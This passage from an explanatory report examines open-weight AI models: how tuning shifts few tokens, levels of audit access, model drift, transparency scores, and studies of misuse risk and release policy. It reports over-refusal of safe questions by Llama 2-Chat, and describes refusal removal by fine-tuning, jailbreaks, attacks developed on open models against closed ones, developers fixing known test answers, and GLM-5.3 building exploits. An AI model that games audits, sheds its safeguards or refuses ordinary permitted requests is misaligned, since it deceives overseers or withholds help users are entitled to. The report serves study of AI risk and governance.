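3. Find where the chat model's next token ranks in the base model's list of likely tokens.

They did this for 1,000 questions with the smallest Llama 2 and its chat version.

| Rank of the chat model's token in the base model's list | Share of tokens |
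|---|---|
| First | 77.7% |
| Second or third | 14.5% |
| Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

Lin and colleagues called the tokens in the last row "shifted". They found similar shares, 5% to 7%, across three pairs of models. Most shifted tokens related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried facts mostly stayed the same. For example, where the chat model wrote "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, the base model would have chosen the same word. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

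Another pair was Llama 2 and a version of Vicuna built on it with only supervised fine-tuning. Vicuna had about as few shifted tokens as Llama 2-Chat, and many of them were the same, so this pattern doesn't seem to require RLHF. But the test can't measure how much RLHF contributed to Llama 2-Chat, because Meta withheld the version from before that stage.

The researchers called alignment tuning "superficial" because of these results. That is well supported as a claim about where the model's knowledge comes from, and it fits GPT-4's exam scores, which were about the same before and after RLHF. It could mislead as a claim about safety, because a few changed tokens can determine whether a model refuses or writes a fraudulent letter. At each step of the comparison, the base model is given what the chat model has already written. Once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot", even a base model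 will probably continue with a refusal, so the rest of the answer counts as unchanged.

The ranking also does not show changes in confidence. If tuning raises a token's probability from 60% to 92%, the token ranks first both before and after, so it counts as unshifted. An auditor who looked only at these shares would miss the effect that OpenAI found in GPT-4. Lin and colleagues also tracked the probabilities, but their headline result was based on the ranks.

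The researchers then tested whether tuning was necessary at all. They began each request with some general instructions and three example conversations written in the friendly, structured style of ChatGPT. With this prompt alone, base models matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and the largest Llama 2-Chat in their own evaluation, which covered helpfulness, safety and other qualities. The result is further evidence that base models already contain most of what a chat model needs.

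Nobody outside OpenAI could have run this study on GPT-4, because it requires access to the base model and to that model's ranking of possible next tokens at every position in the answer.

### Levels of access for an audit

"Access" can mean several things between a chat window and a full copy of the weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out five kinds. (Stephen Casper also led the 2026 review of safeguards for open weights.)

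| Access | What the auditor can do or see | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks and automatic searches for bad answers | GPT-4 for most users in 2023 |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as token probabilities | Attacks that use the probabilities as a guide | An API that returns probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Run any test on the model without being able to copy it | Attacks that use gradients, study of the model's internals, and fine-tuning | A research API built for auditors |
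| White-box | Hold the weights | All of the above, with no one else's involvement | Llama 2 |
| Outside-the-box | Read the data, code, documentation and internal test results | Tracing a problem to the data or to a decision | OLMo, and in small part Llama 2's paper |

A gradient shows how a small change to the input would change the output, so an attacker with access to it can improve an attack step by step instead of guessing. Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds of access. A developer can grant it without releasing the weights, or release the weights alone.

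Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model panders to its users' politics. Asking it questions might reveal the pandering or miss it. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it doesn't, the model can hardly be treating them differently. This is sound in principle, but a capable model will almost certainly keep track of something the user has just said, so the test would seldom rule out pandering. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

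It is easier to argue that open weights led to stronger attacks. According to the same paper, researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. Open weights thus helped outsiders find flaws in closed models. People who want to exploit those flaws can use the same technique.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) places more value on black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that querying works the same way whatever is inside the system and shows how the system behaves in practice. Seeing behavior in practice matters for open models too, because a company that builds a product on Llama 2 adds its own system prompt and filters, which a test of the bare weights does not cover. Meta's original system prompt, for instance, had made Llama 2-Chat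 refuse many more safe questions. However, a black-box test is accurate only if the auditor gets the same model as the customers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer that knows the test questions can also fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

### Fine-tuning through an API

In 2023 OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API. The customer uploads examples, and OpenAI trains a private version of the model on them but keeps the weights on its servers. Casper and colleagues mention this service as a step towards de facto white-box access. An auditor can use it to test how easily a small amount of training brings back behavior that the developer had trained the model to avoid, which can't be tested by prompting.

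Customers who fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI start from the tuned model and can't see the base model, so they can measure how strong the refusals are but not what behavior RLHF replaced. OpenAI also chooses the training method and can reject data it considers harmful. That is reasonable for ordinary customers, but it hinders auditors who need to train on such data.

A fuller research API might get around some of this. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors develop tests on a mock version of the model that they can fully access, then submit the tests for the developer to run on the real one. Such an API is hard to design because a clever user could reconstruct the weights from some harmless-looking outputs. Alternatively, auditors could work at the developer's offices. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than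 300 of them.

### How researchers have used open weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied how researchers use model weights. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 uses that required the weights, in 242 papers. Llama 2 accounted for 58. They also reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models, 137 of which had used one.

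From these papers they drew up eight broad uses. Five were possible only with the weights:

- continuing the pretraining on new text
- compressing the model
- combining it with another model
- modifying its structure
- measuring how well it runs on particular hardware

Researchers mostly needed a model's weights to fine-tune it or examine its internals, since APIs offered only limited versions of both. They could prompt a model without its weights, and they did little else with closed models.

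Miller and colleagues picked popular open models and kept only the uses that needed weights, so the 258 and the 137 depend on how many papers they read and don't show that researchers prefer open models. They acknowledge that some researchers prefer closed models for prompting, because the best models tend to be closed and using them doesn't require any hardware. The list of uses is more informative than the counts. Much safety testing, including the XSTest study of over-refusal, is done by prompting, which closed models allow. But prompting a closed model usually doesn't let researchers compare it before and after tuning.

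### Changes in ChatGPT's behavior

Even prompting is harder to rely on when the developer can change the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. On the best-known one, deciding whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

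Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study confused capability with behavior. In the first version of the paper, every number tested was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as one would expect if the model had merely switched its default guess. They made a similar point about a coding test, where the newer model lost marks for adding formatting that stopped its code from running directly, even though the code itself could still be correct.

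Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, which produced the figures of 84% and 51% and reduced the fall in accuracy from 95 percentage points to 33. Half the numbers were now prime, so the June version did no better than guessing. The researchers attributed part of the remaining fall to GPT-4 being less likely to reason step by step when prompted to.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this doesn't show a loss of ability. OpenAI's own exam results suggest that tuning can change how a model answers without changing its knowledge much. But for most purposes an audit is about behavior. A hospital that tested a chatbot's advice in March would want to know that the June version answers differently, even if a different prompt could still produce the old answers. So the researchers' recommendation that someone should monitor these services continuously still holds.

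*ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some of them every day. Such a record can show when the answers changed, but not whether OpenAI had retrained the model, edited its instructions or done something else. The project did not try to explain the changes.

Withdrawal of a model is a worse problem for anyone who wants to repeat an experiment. OpenAI, for example, withdrew Codex on three days' notice. Miller and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of relying on closed models, since findings about a retired version are impossible to replicate. Llama 2-Chat's faults are at least stable. Someone who doubts the refusal rates in XSTest can download the same weights today and ask the same 250 questions.

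### Access that only a closed provider can give

Stable weights are less desirable when a model has a dangerous fault. A closed provider can see how people use its model, correct the model's faults and cut off abusers. Those corrections cause some of the drift that frustrates researchers. The provider can also give selected testers more access than the public gets.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk try to make the model misbehave. They tested early versions that the public never saw. One expert got an early version to write out steps for making a dangerous chemical, so OpenAI collected more training data to make the model refuse such requests, and the released version refused. If OpenAI had published the early version's weights for anyone to test, anyone could also have used them to get those steps.

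In late 2024 the British and American governments' AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published their findings. Such testing would be at least as valuable for models with open weights, because the developer can't recall the weights if testers find a problem after release.

Outsiders can answer some questions only with the provider's records. Suppose a company's agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) broke into someone else's systems during a test. An investigator could not work out what had happened from a copy of the weights, because the weights don't contain a record of what those particular agents did and wrote. If the same thing happened with an open model on private servers, there might be no records to ask for.

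In October 2026, Anthropic said it had given six people from METR, an independent evaluation group, access similar to an employee's, according to the Japanese news digest *今週のAIニュース12選* (FORSMILE, 2026). Such access could include the base model, the tuning data and the people who made the decisions, which is far more than anyone got by downloading Llama 2.

### Who chooses the auditor

Developers agreed to all of this outside testing and could have refused. OpenAI picked its 50 experts and wrote the published account of what they found. Röttger and colleagues did not need Meta's permission to test Llama 2-Chat, and Meta had no say in what they published. They also tested GPT-4, but OpenAI could have closed their account. It is hard to know how many investigations never took place because a developer expected to be embarrassed.

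Financial auditing partly solves the problem of giving outsiders access to confidential information. Companies show auditors their accounts under contracts that forbid leaks, and United States law also requires auditors to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI. They also argue that anyone who publishes an audit should state their access and methods, because "we found no problems" means little if the auditors could only type in questions. Disclosing these details would take developers almost no effort and would help readers judge reports they cannot check.

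Legal protection for auditors seems more important than how much access they have. An auditor who has the weights but is barred by contract from publishing does less for the public than one who has an ordinary account and can publish freely. The best arrangement would combine deep access with a right to publish, subject to a short delay for dangerous details, but developers have little reason to offer this unless a law or a large customer requires it.

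### Transparency scores and training data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they publicly disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the first edition, published in October 2023, ten companies averaged 37.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the latest edition, from December 2025:

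| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change of method. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and companies used these to disclose new information. For 2025 the researchers replaced many of the questions and made some stricter, which explains part of the fall since then. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, only 30% of those contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74%.

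Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025. Meta lost 29 points in the final year, although it continued to release open weights. Wan and colleagues found that open developers scored higher on average, but this was mostly because IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more widely used, averaged 30.

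The clearest example is training data, which has been among the most poorly disclosed subjects in all three editions of the index, for open and closed models alike. Weights don't contain a list of the documents used to train them. Someone with a copy of Llama 2 can check whether it continues a known passage word for word. If it does, the passage was very probably in the training text, but the model may also have been trained on passages it didn't memorise.

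This limits even simple audits. To check whether GPT-4 had seen its exam questions in advance, OpenAI searched its pretraining data for short strings from the questions. It found matches for 39% of the questions on a law school admission test and about 25% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and calculated that they had made little difference to the scores. It also found that it had accidentally mixed parts of another benchmark into the training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. Outsiders can't run this search for GPT-4 or Llama 2 because it requires the training text, which they can't get from Llama 2's weights. In the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

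## Testing whether open weights add to the risk of misuse

Open weights let auditors examine a model, but they also let anyone retrain it to answer harmful requests. Since 2023 researchers have tried to measure how much this adds to the risk of serious misuse, mostly by testing whether models help people plan biological attacks or break into computers. The early studies did not show that open weights added much to the risk. By autumn 2026, however, an open model could write working cyberattacks about as often as a closed model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release.

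### The pandemic study of 2023

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access…* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) tested the most alarming argument against release. At a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 17 people pretended to be bioterrorists trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Participants ranged from people who knew no biology to graduate students in the field. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it.

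The participants questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2. One was Meta's finished chat model, which the paper calls "Base" although it is not a base model in the usual sense. The other, "Spicy", was a copy that outside developers had tuned to answer everything, for about $200. Participants had to state their murderous intentions openly, and 11 of the 17 strictly followed this rule. The researchers used Meta's model as a stand-in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and it refused almost every time. Spicy almost always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics.

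Participants had one to three hours and could also search the web. The researchers checked the chat logs against a private list of what an attacker would need to know. No participant had found all of it, though one came close, and the researchers got the missing information from Spicy themselves by asking the right questions. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were.

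The experiment supports the claim about safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of how useful the model was, because no group worked with the internet alone. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this criticism and added that the study had not tested whether people could get the same help by jailbreaking a closed model, which means wording requests to get around its refusals. Gopal and colleagues had drawn up their list from online and published sources, so the information was available without a model.

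They had anticipated the objection, and claimed that a model saves beginners from searching through many pages and helps them judge which ideas would work, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". This is plausible, since people use chatbots for everyday tasks for the same reason. But they could have measured this benefit with a comparison group, for example by timing how long people took to find each item with and without the model. The time saved might have been small, because Spicy made up facts and citations that wasted a good deal of participants' time.

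### RAND's comparison with the internet

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared teams that had only the internet with teams that also had a chatbot, a comparison Gopal and colleagues had left out. The researchers, from the American research organisation RAND, formed 12 teams of three people with relevant research experience. Each team planned a biological attack for one of four invented groups, such as a doomsday cult, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. Of the three teams planning for each group, one had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. RAND assigned the teams at random and used two chatbots, which it did not name.

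Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). An attack needs sound biology and sound logistics, so the researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

viability = √( biological score × operational score )

This lowers the scores of plans that are strong in one area but weak in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

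| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and chatbot A (4) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and chatbot B (4) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Either chatbot (8) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the chatbots made no difference. None of these is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and no plan was good enough to use. But with so few teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The published statistics imply a margin of about one point either way on the combined result, so the chatbots might have lowered viability by up to 1.2 points or raised it by up to 0.8.

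Chatbot A also refused many of the detailed questions, and its teams mostly used Google instead. RAND therefore tested models with working safeguards, while Gopal and colleagues worried about models without them. An extra team of jailbreaking experts produced the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this to the team's careful reading of academic papers.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that RAND had overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had studied only planning. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, noting that they had tested models from the summer of 2023 and had not measured how far those models were from being useful. But RAND later published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey,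 2025), which argued, from examples of what newer models could do, that these could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues wanted studies of misuse to ask the same set of questions. Their framework measures marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already allow. (In the argument about irreversible release, this was the quantity L.) Their group included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which publish open models, but they borrowed the method from computer security, where analysts have long listed threats and defences in this way. It has six steps, which they applied to the automated search for flaws in software:

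1. **Identify the threat.** Say who would do what, and with what resources. Here, lone hackers, small groups or governments would use a model to find flaws they could exploit.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it crashes. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with them all.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Companies use several layers of protection, pay outsiders to report bugs, and can run the same tools on their own software first.
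4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. Keeping a model closed would not necessarily have helped, because a request to find the flaws in some code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or the programmer who wrote it.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Models can improve fuzzers, explain what a piece of malware does and watch for signs of an attack.
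6. **State the assumptions.** The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

They judged the marginal risk to be low, which was reasonable for models like Llama 2. But that judgment rests mostly on the sixth step, and the 2026 tests cast doubt on its assumptions.

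The framework doesn't always support release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people and found considerable marginal risk. Users could tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on a phone or laptop and ignore any filter. There were already documented victims.

The researchers then examined seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The complete one dealt with computer-generated images of child sexual abuse. Four of the others, including the one by Gopal and colleagues, gave no evidence of marginal risk. A study of personalised scam emails did not cover whether email filters would catch them. A study of disinformation included how much models would save propagandists on writing, but not the cost of running fake accounts and keeping them from being banned, which is probably higher. Kapoor and colleagues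 pointed out that an incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but can't show that open weights would increase it.

### Whether a single assessment can justify a permanent release

A marginal-risk assessment describes a model at one moment, but the model's weights stay available permanently. Other people can later tune the model, give it better tools or run it more cheaply. Tse and colleagues make this objection, using DeepSeek-R1 as their example. They argue that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical when a model's safeguards are weak, and that later tuning can weaken those safeguards further. They propose deciding in advance which events should trigger a new assessment. A new assessment can warn defenders and inform the next release, but it can't withdraw weights that are already public.

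The risk a particular model adds also shrinks as better ones come out, as it did with LLaMA, so the permanence of a release is by itself a smaller problem for the framework than it first appears.

Comparing each new model with the best existing open model creates a bigger problem, because the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 60 points on some scale, and the best open model scores 40. Seven developers could take turns releasing a model three points better than the last. Each could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the seventh model would score 61. To avoid this, a developer also needs a limit on absolute risk, meaning the total harm a model could do regardless of what else is available.

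Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework couldn't settle release decisions. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its own researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual practice of reporting how often the released version refuses, since an attacker will use a modified one. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build such a model from scratch. They then played this part with OpenAI's own training methods:

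- To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.
- For biology, they also trained it to research questions with a web browser, using public and private sets of expert questions.
- For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's tests, where it scored one point higher. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. In hacking, the extra training hardly helped. Gpt-oss still scored below o3, and no model could complete the attacks on simulated networks without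 hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the retrained model fell short of OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat. Wallace and colleagues thought the release would add at most a little to what open models could do in biology, and this contributed to the decision to go ahead.

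The researchers probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over the other open models, because they did not retrain those models in the same way. For biology, however, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most that an attacker could get by evading o3's safeguards. Real attackers had to get past those safeguards, so the scores may understate how much gpt-oss added to what they could do.

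Wallace and colleagues also acknowledged that most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, that the training sets were small, and that an attacker with better tools might get more out of the model. They recognised that many small increases in risk can add up, and recommended that developers consider absolute risk alongside marginal risk. OpenAI both set the threshold and wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in the outcome. Even so, the testing was far more serious than any Meta had reported for Llama 2's base models.

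### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both bodies matched each open model they tested with a closed model that had performed about as well, then compared the release dates. In the table, the Opus models are Anthropic's and GPT-5.3-Codex is OpenAI's.

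| Test | Open model | Closed models with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

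The simulated networks are closer to a real attack than the short tasks are. In the main one, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A real company would probably be harder to attack, because these networks have no staff or software defending them. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. They were also cheaper to run. A long attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

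An open model can be only a short time behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 21% for GLM-5.2, 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write code that exploits known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The last two models had brought a sudden jump in April, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would soon make the same jump.

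CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's refusals without altering the weights. The model refused most of the openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit. An attacker or a security researcher could request the same work, a difficulty that Kapoor and colleagues had described.

### GLM-5.3 and the dispute over its release

Z.ai's next model made the jump within about four months. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws in software. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, while selected security partners used the model under controlled conditions. Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety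 as its reason for delaying a release.

Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The delay set a useful precedent and gave the partners a chance to report some flaws early, but it was short for organisations that had to repair and update their software. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were released. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for months and given it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

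*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the model, which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays the main figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks involving other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

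These differences are too small to show that either model is better, so on these tests GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. One of Anthropic's researchers also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

How much marginal risk GLM-5.3 adds depends on what it is compared with. Its release added little to what AI could do, because closed models could already do the same things. Attackers gained more, because the public could not use Mythos Preview and the closed models on sale came with filters and account bans. Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with what attackers could already use when they say that it significantly increases the abilities available to malicious actors. That is the better comparison for judging misuse,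 but they tried simple attacks, and attackers have got past the safeguards of leading closed models with more elaborate ones. Anthropic was also judging a competitor's product against its own.

Defenders of open weights reply that the same abilities help the people who protect software, and Fasano and colleagues accept this. Z.ai made this argument when it announced the model, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Others are more concerned about who controls AI. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. It also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open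 models. That may be a good reason to accept some extra risk of misuse, but it doesn't reduce that risk.

### What harm people have recorded

All of these tests measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, and there is much less evidence of actual harm. Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

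The lack of known cases is evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, because investigators would probably have traced at least one of them to GLM-5.3. It is weaker evidence against a few attacks, because people can run the model on their own machines, where no provider keeps a record, and investigators can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it. Suppose someone thought there was a 30% chance that attackers had already used the model in a serious attack, and a 10% chance that investigators would have traced such an attack to it by October. Hearing of no cases should then lower the 30% only to about 28%. If investigators had a 60% chance of tracing it, the estimate should fall to about 15%. These numbers are invented, but the chance of tracing an attack is surely lower for a model that people run privately than for one whose provider can search its logs.

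The nearest thing to a recorded case came in August, just before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent consists of a model and ordinary software that directs it, and open-source agent software can also run on a closed model. Without knowing which model the attackers used, nobody can say whether open weights made the attack possible.

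In one recorded case, an open model also helped a defender. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards kept leading American models from helping, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

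## How governments, companies and researchers argued over release

Supporters and critics of open release set out their positions within about a month of each other in autumn 2023, when neither side had much evidence and governments were starting to write rules on open weights. Hugging Face later got one of the benefits supporters had promised when it turned to GLM-5.2 because American models refused its requests. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 found one of the dangers critics had warned about.

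### The positions of autumn 2023

In September, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Elizabeth Seger, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and her co-authors thought that the models of the day had probably not reached that level. Their more original contribution was a list of other ways to get what people valued about openness:

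- **Outside testing.** Auditors could get the weights privately, and members of the public could earn bounties for reporting dangerous behavior. An early OpenAI trial of bounties for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 worth of prizes, though few told the company anything new.
- **Research.** Vetted groups could download the weights, with a unique fingerprint in each copy so that the developer could trace a leak.
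- **New products.** Outside developers could write plugins, which the company or an auditor would review before publication.
- **Shared control.** Companies could let public assemblies or democratically chosen boards take part in important decisions.

The developer keeps control in nearly all of these arrangements. Seger and colleagues recognised that a company could pick friendly auditors and favour researchers whose work suited it, so they suggested that an independent body decide who gets access. Nobody had that power in 2023, so in practice they were asking researchers to give up existing access for access that somebody might later provide.

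Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in reply in October, and it eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. The statement accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the idea that tight control is the only protection "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

Someone could have agreed with both positions. Seger and colleagues opposed releasing some future models, while the signatories opposed keeping models closed by default and admitted that they disagreed among themselves about how to manage releases. Neither group said how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer should withhold it, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to release a finished model.

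Some signatories had a financial interest, including two people from Meta, three from Mistral AI, two from Hugging Face and an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla was also investing in AI for its products and had set up a research laboratory, Mozilla.ai. Other signatories, such as the journalist Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier, had no model to sell.

### Concentration of power

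The signatories warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and harm competition. If a few companies control all the best models, they decide what the models refuse to do, who may use them and at what price, and they answer mainly to their shareholders. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI gave this as the reason for releasing Stable Diffusion, saying he trusted the community more than "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world".

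Seger and colleagues tested this argument by splitting control over AI into four parts. Open weights do most to spread *development*, since outsiders can adapt a model, as Stanford did with LLaMA. They also spread *use*, although most people need someone else to build an interface. They spread some of the *profits*, but the original developer can absorb outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. They do least to spread *governance*, meaning a say in decisions about AI. The public had no more influence over Meta's decision to release Llama 2's weights than over OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4's.

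Training a leading model from scratch also cost $10 million to $100 million, so people who relied on open weights still had to wait for a large company to release the next one. But no company could withdraw the weights they already had, a protection that none of the proposed alternatives offers. Seger later emphasized concentrated power as a reason for open models, which is consistent with opposing the release of the most dangerous ones.

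### Many eyes and the comparison with software

Open-source programmers have long argued that if enough people examine a program, somebody will spot each flaw. More reviewers help even if none of them is especially good. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. A team of ten inside a company would have an 18% chance of finding it, while a hundred outsiders would have an 87% chance.

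With ordinary software, finding a flaw often takes more work than fixing it, because the developer writes a patch and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Seger and colleagues used five factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to examine whether this holds for AI models.

| Question | Ordinary software | Model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often, because they can find flaws by themselves | Less often, because the weights make new attacks possible |
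| Can people use what the developer publishes? | Yes, with programming skill | Yes, and running or tuning a model costs far less than training one |
| Will many people help to find a solution? | Usually | Some will, but the research takes time and computing power |
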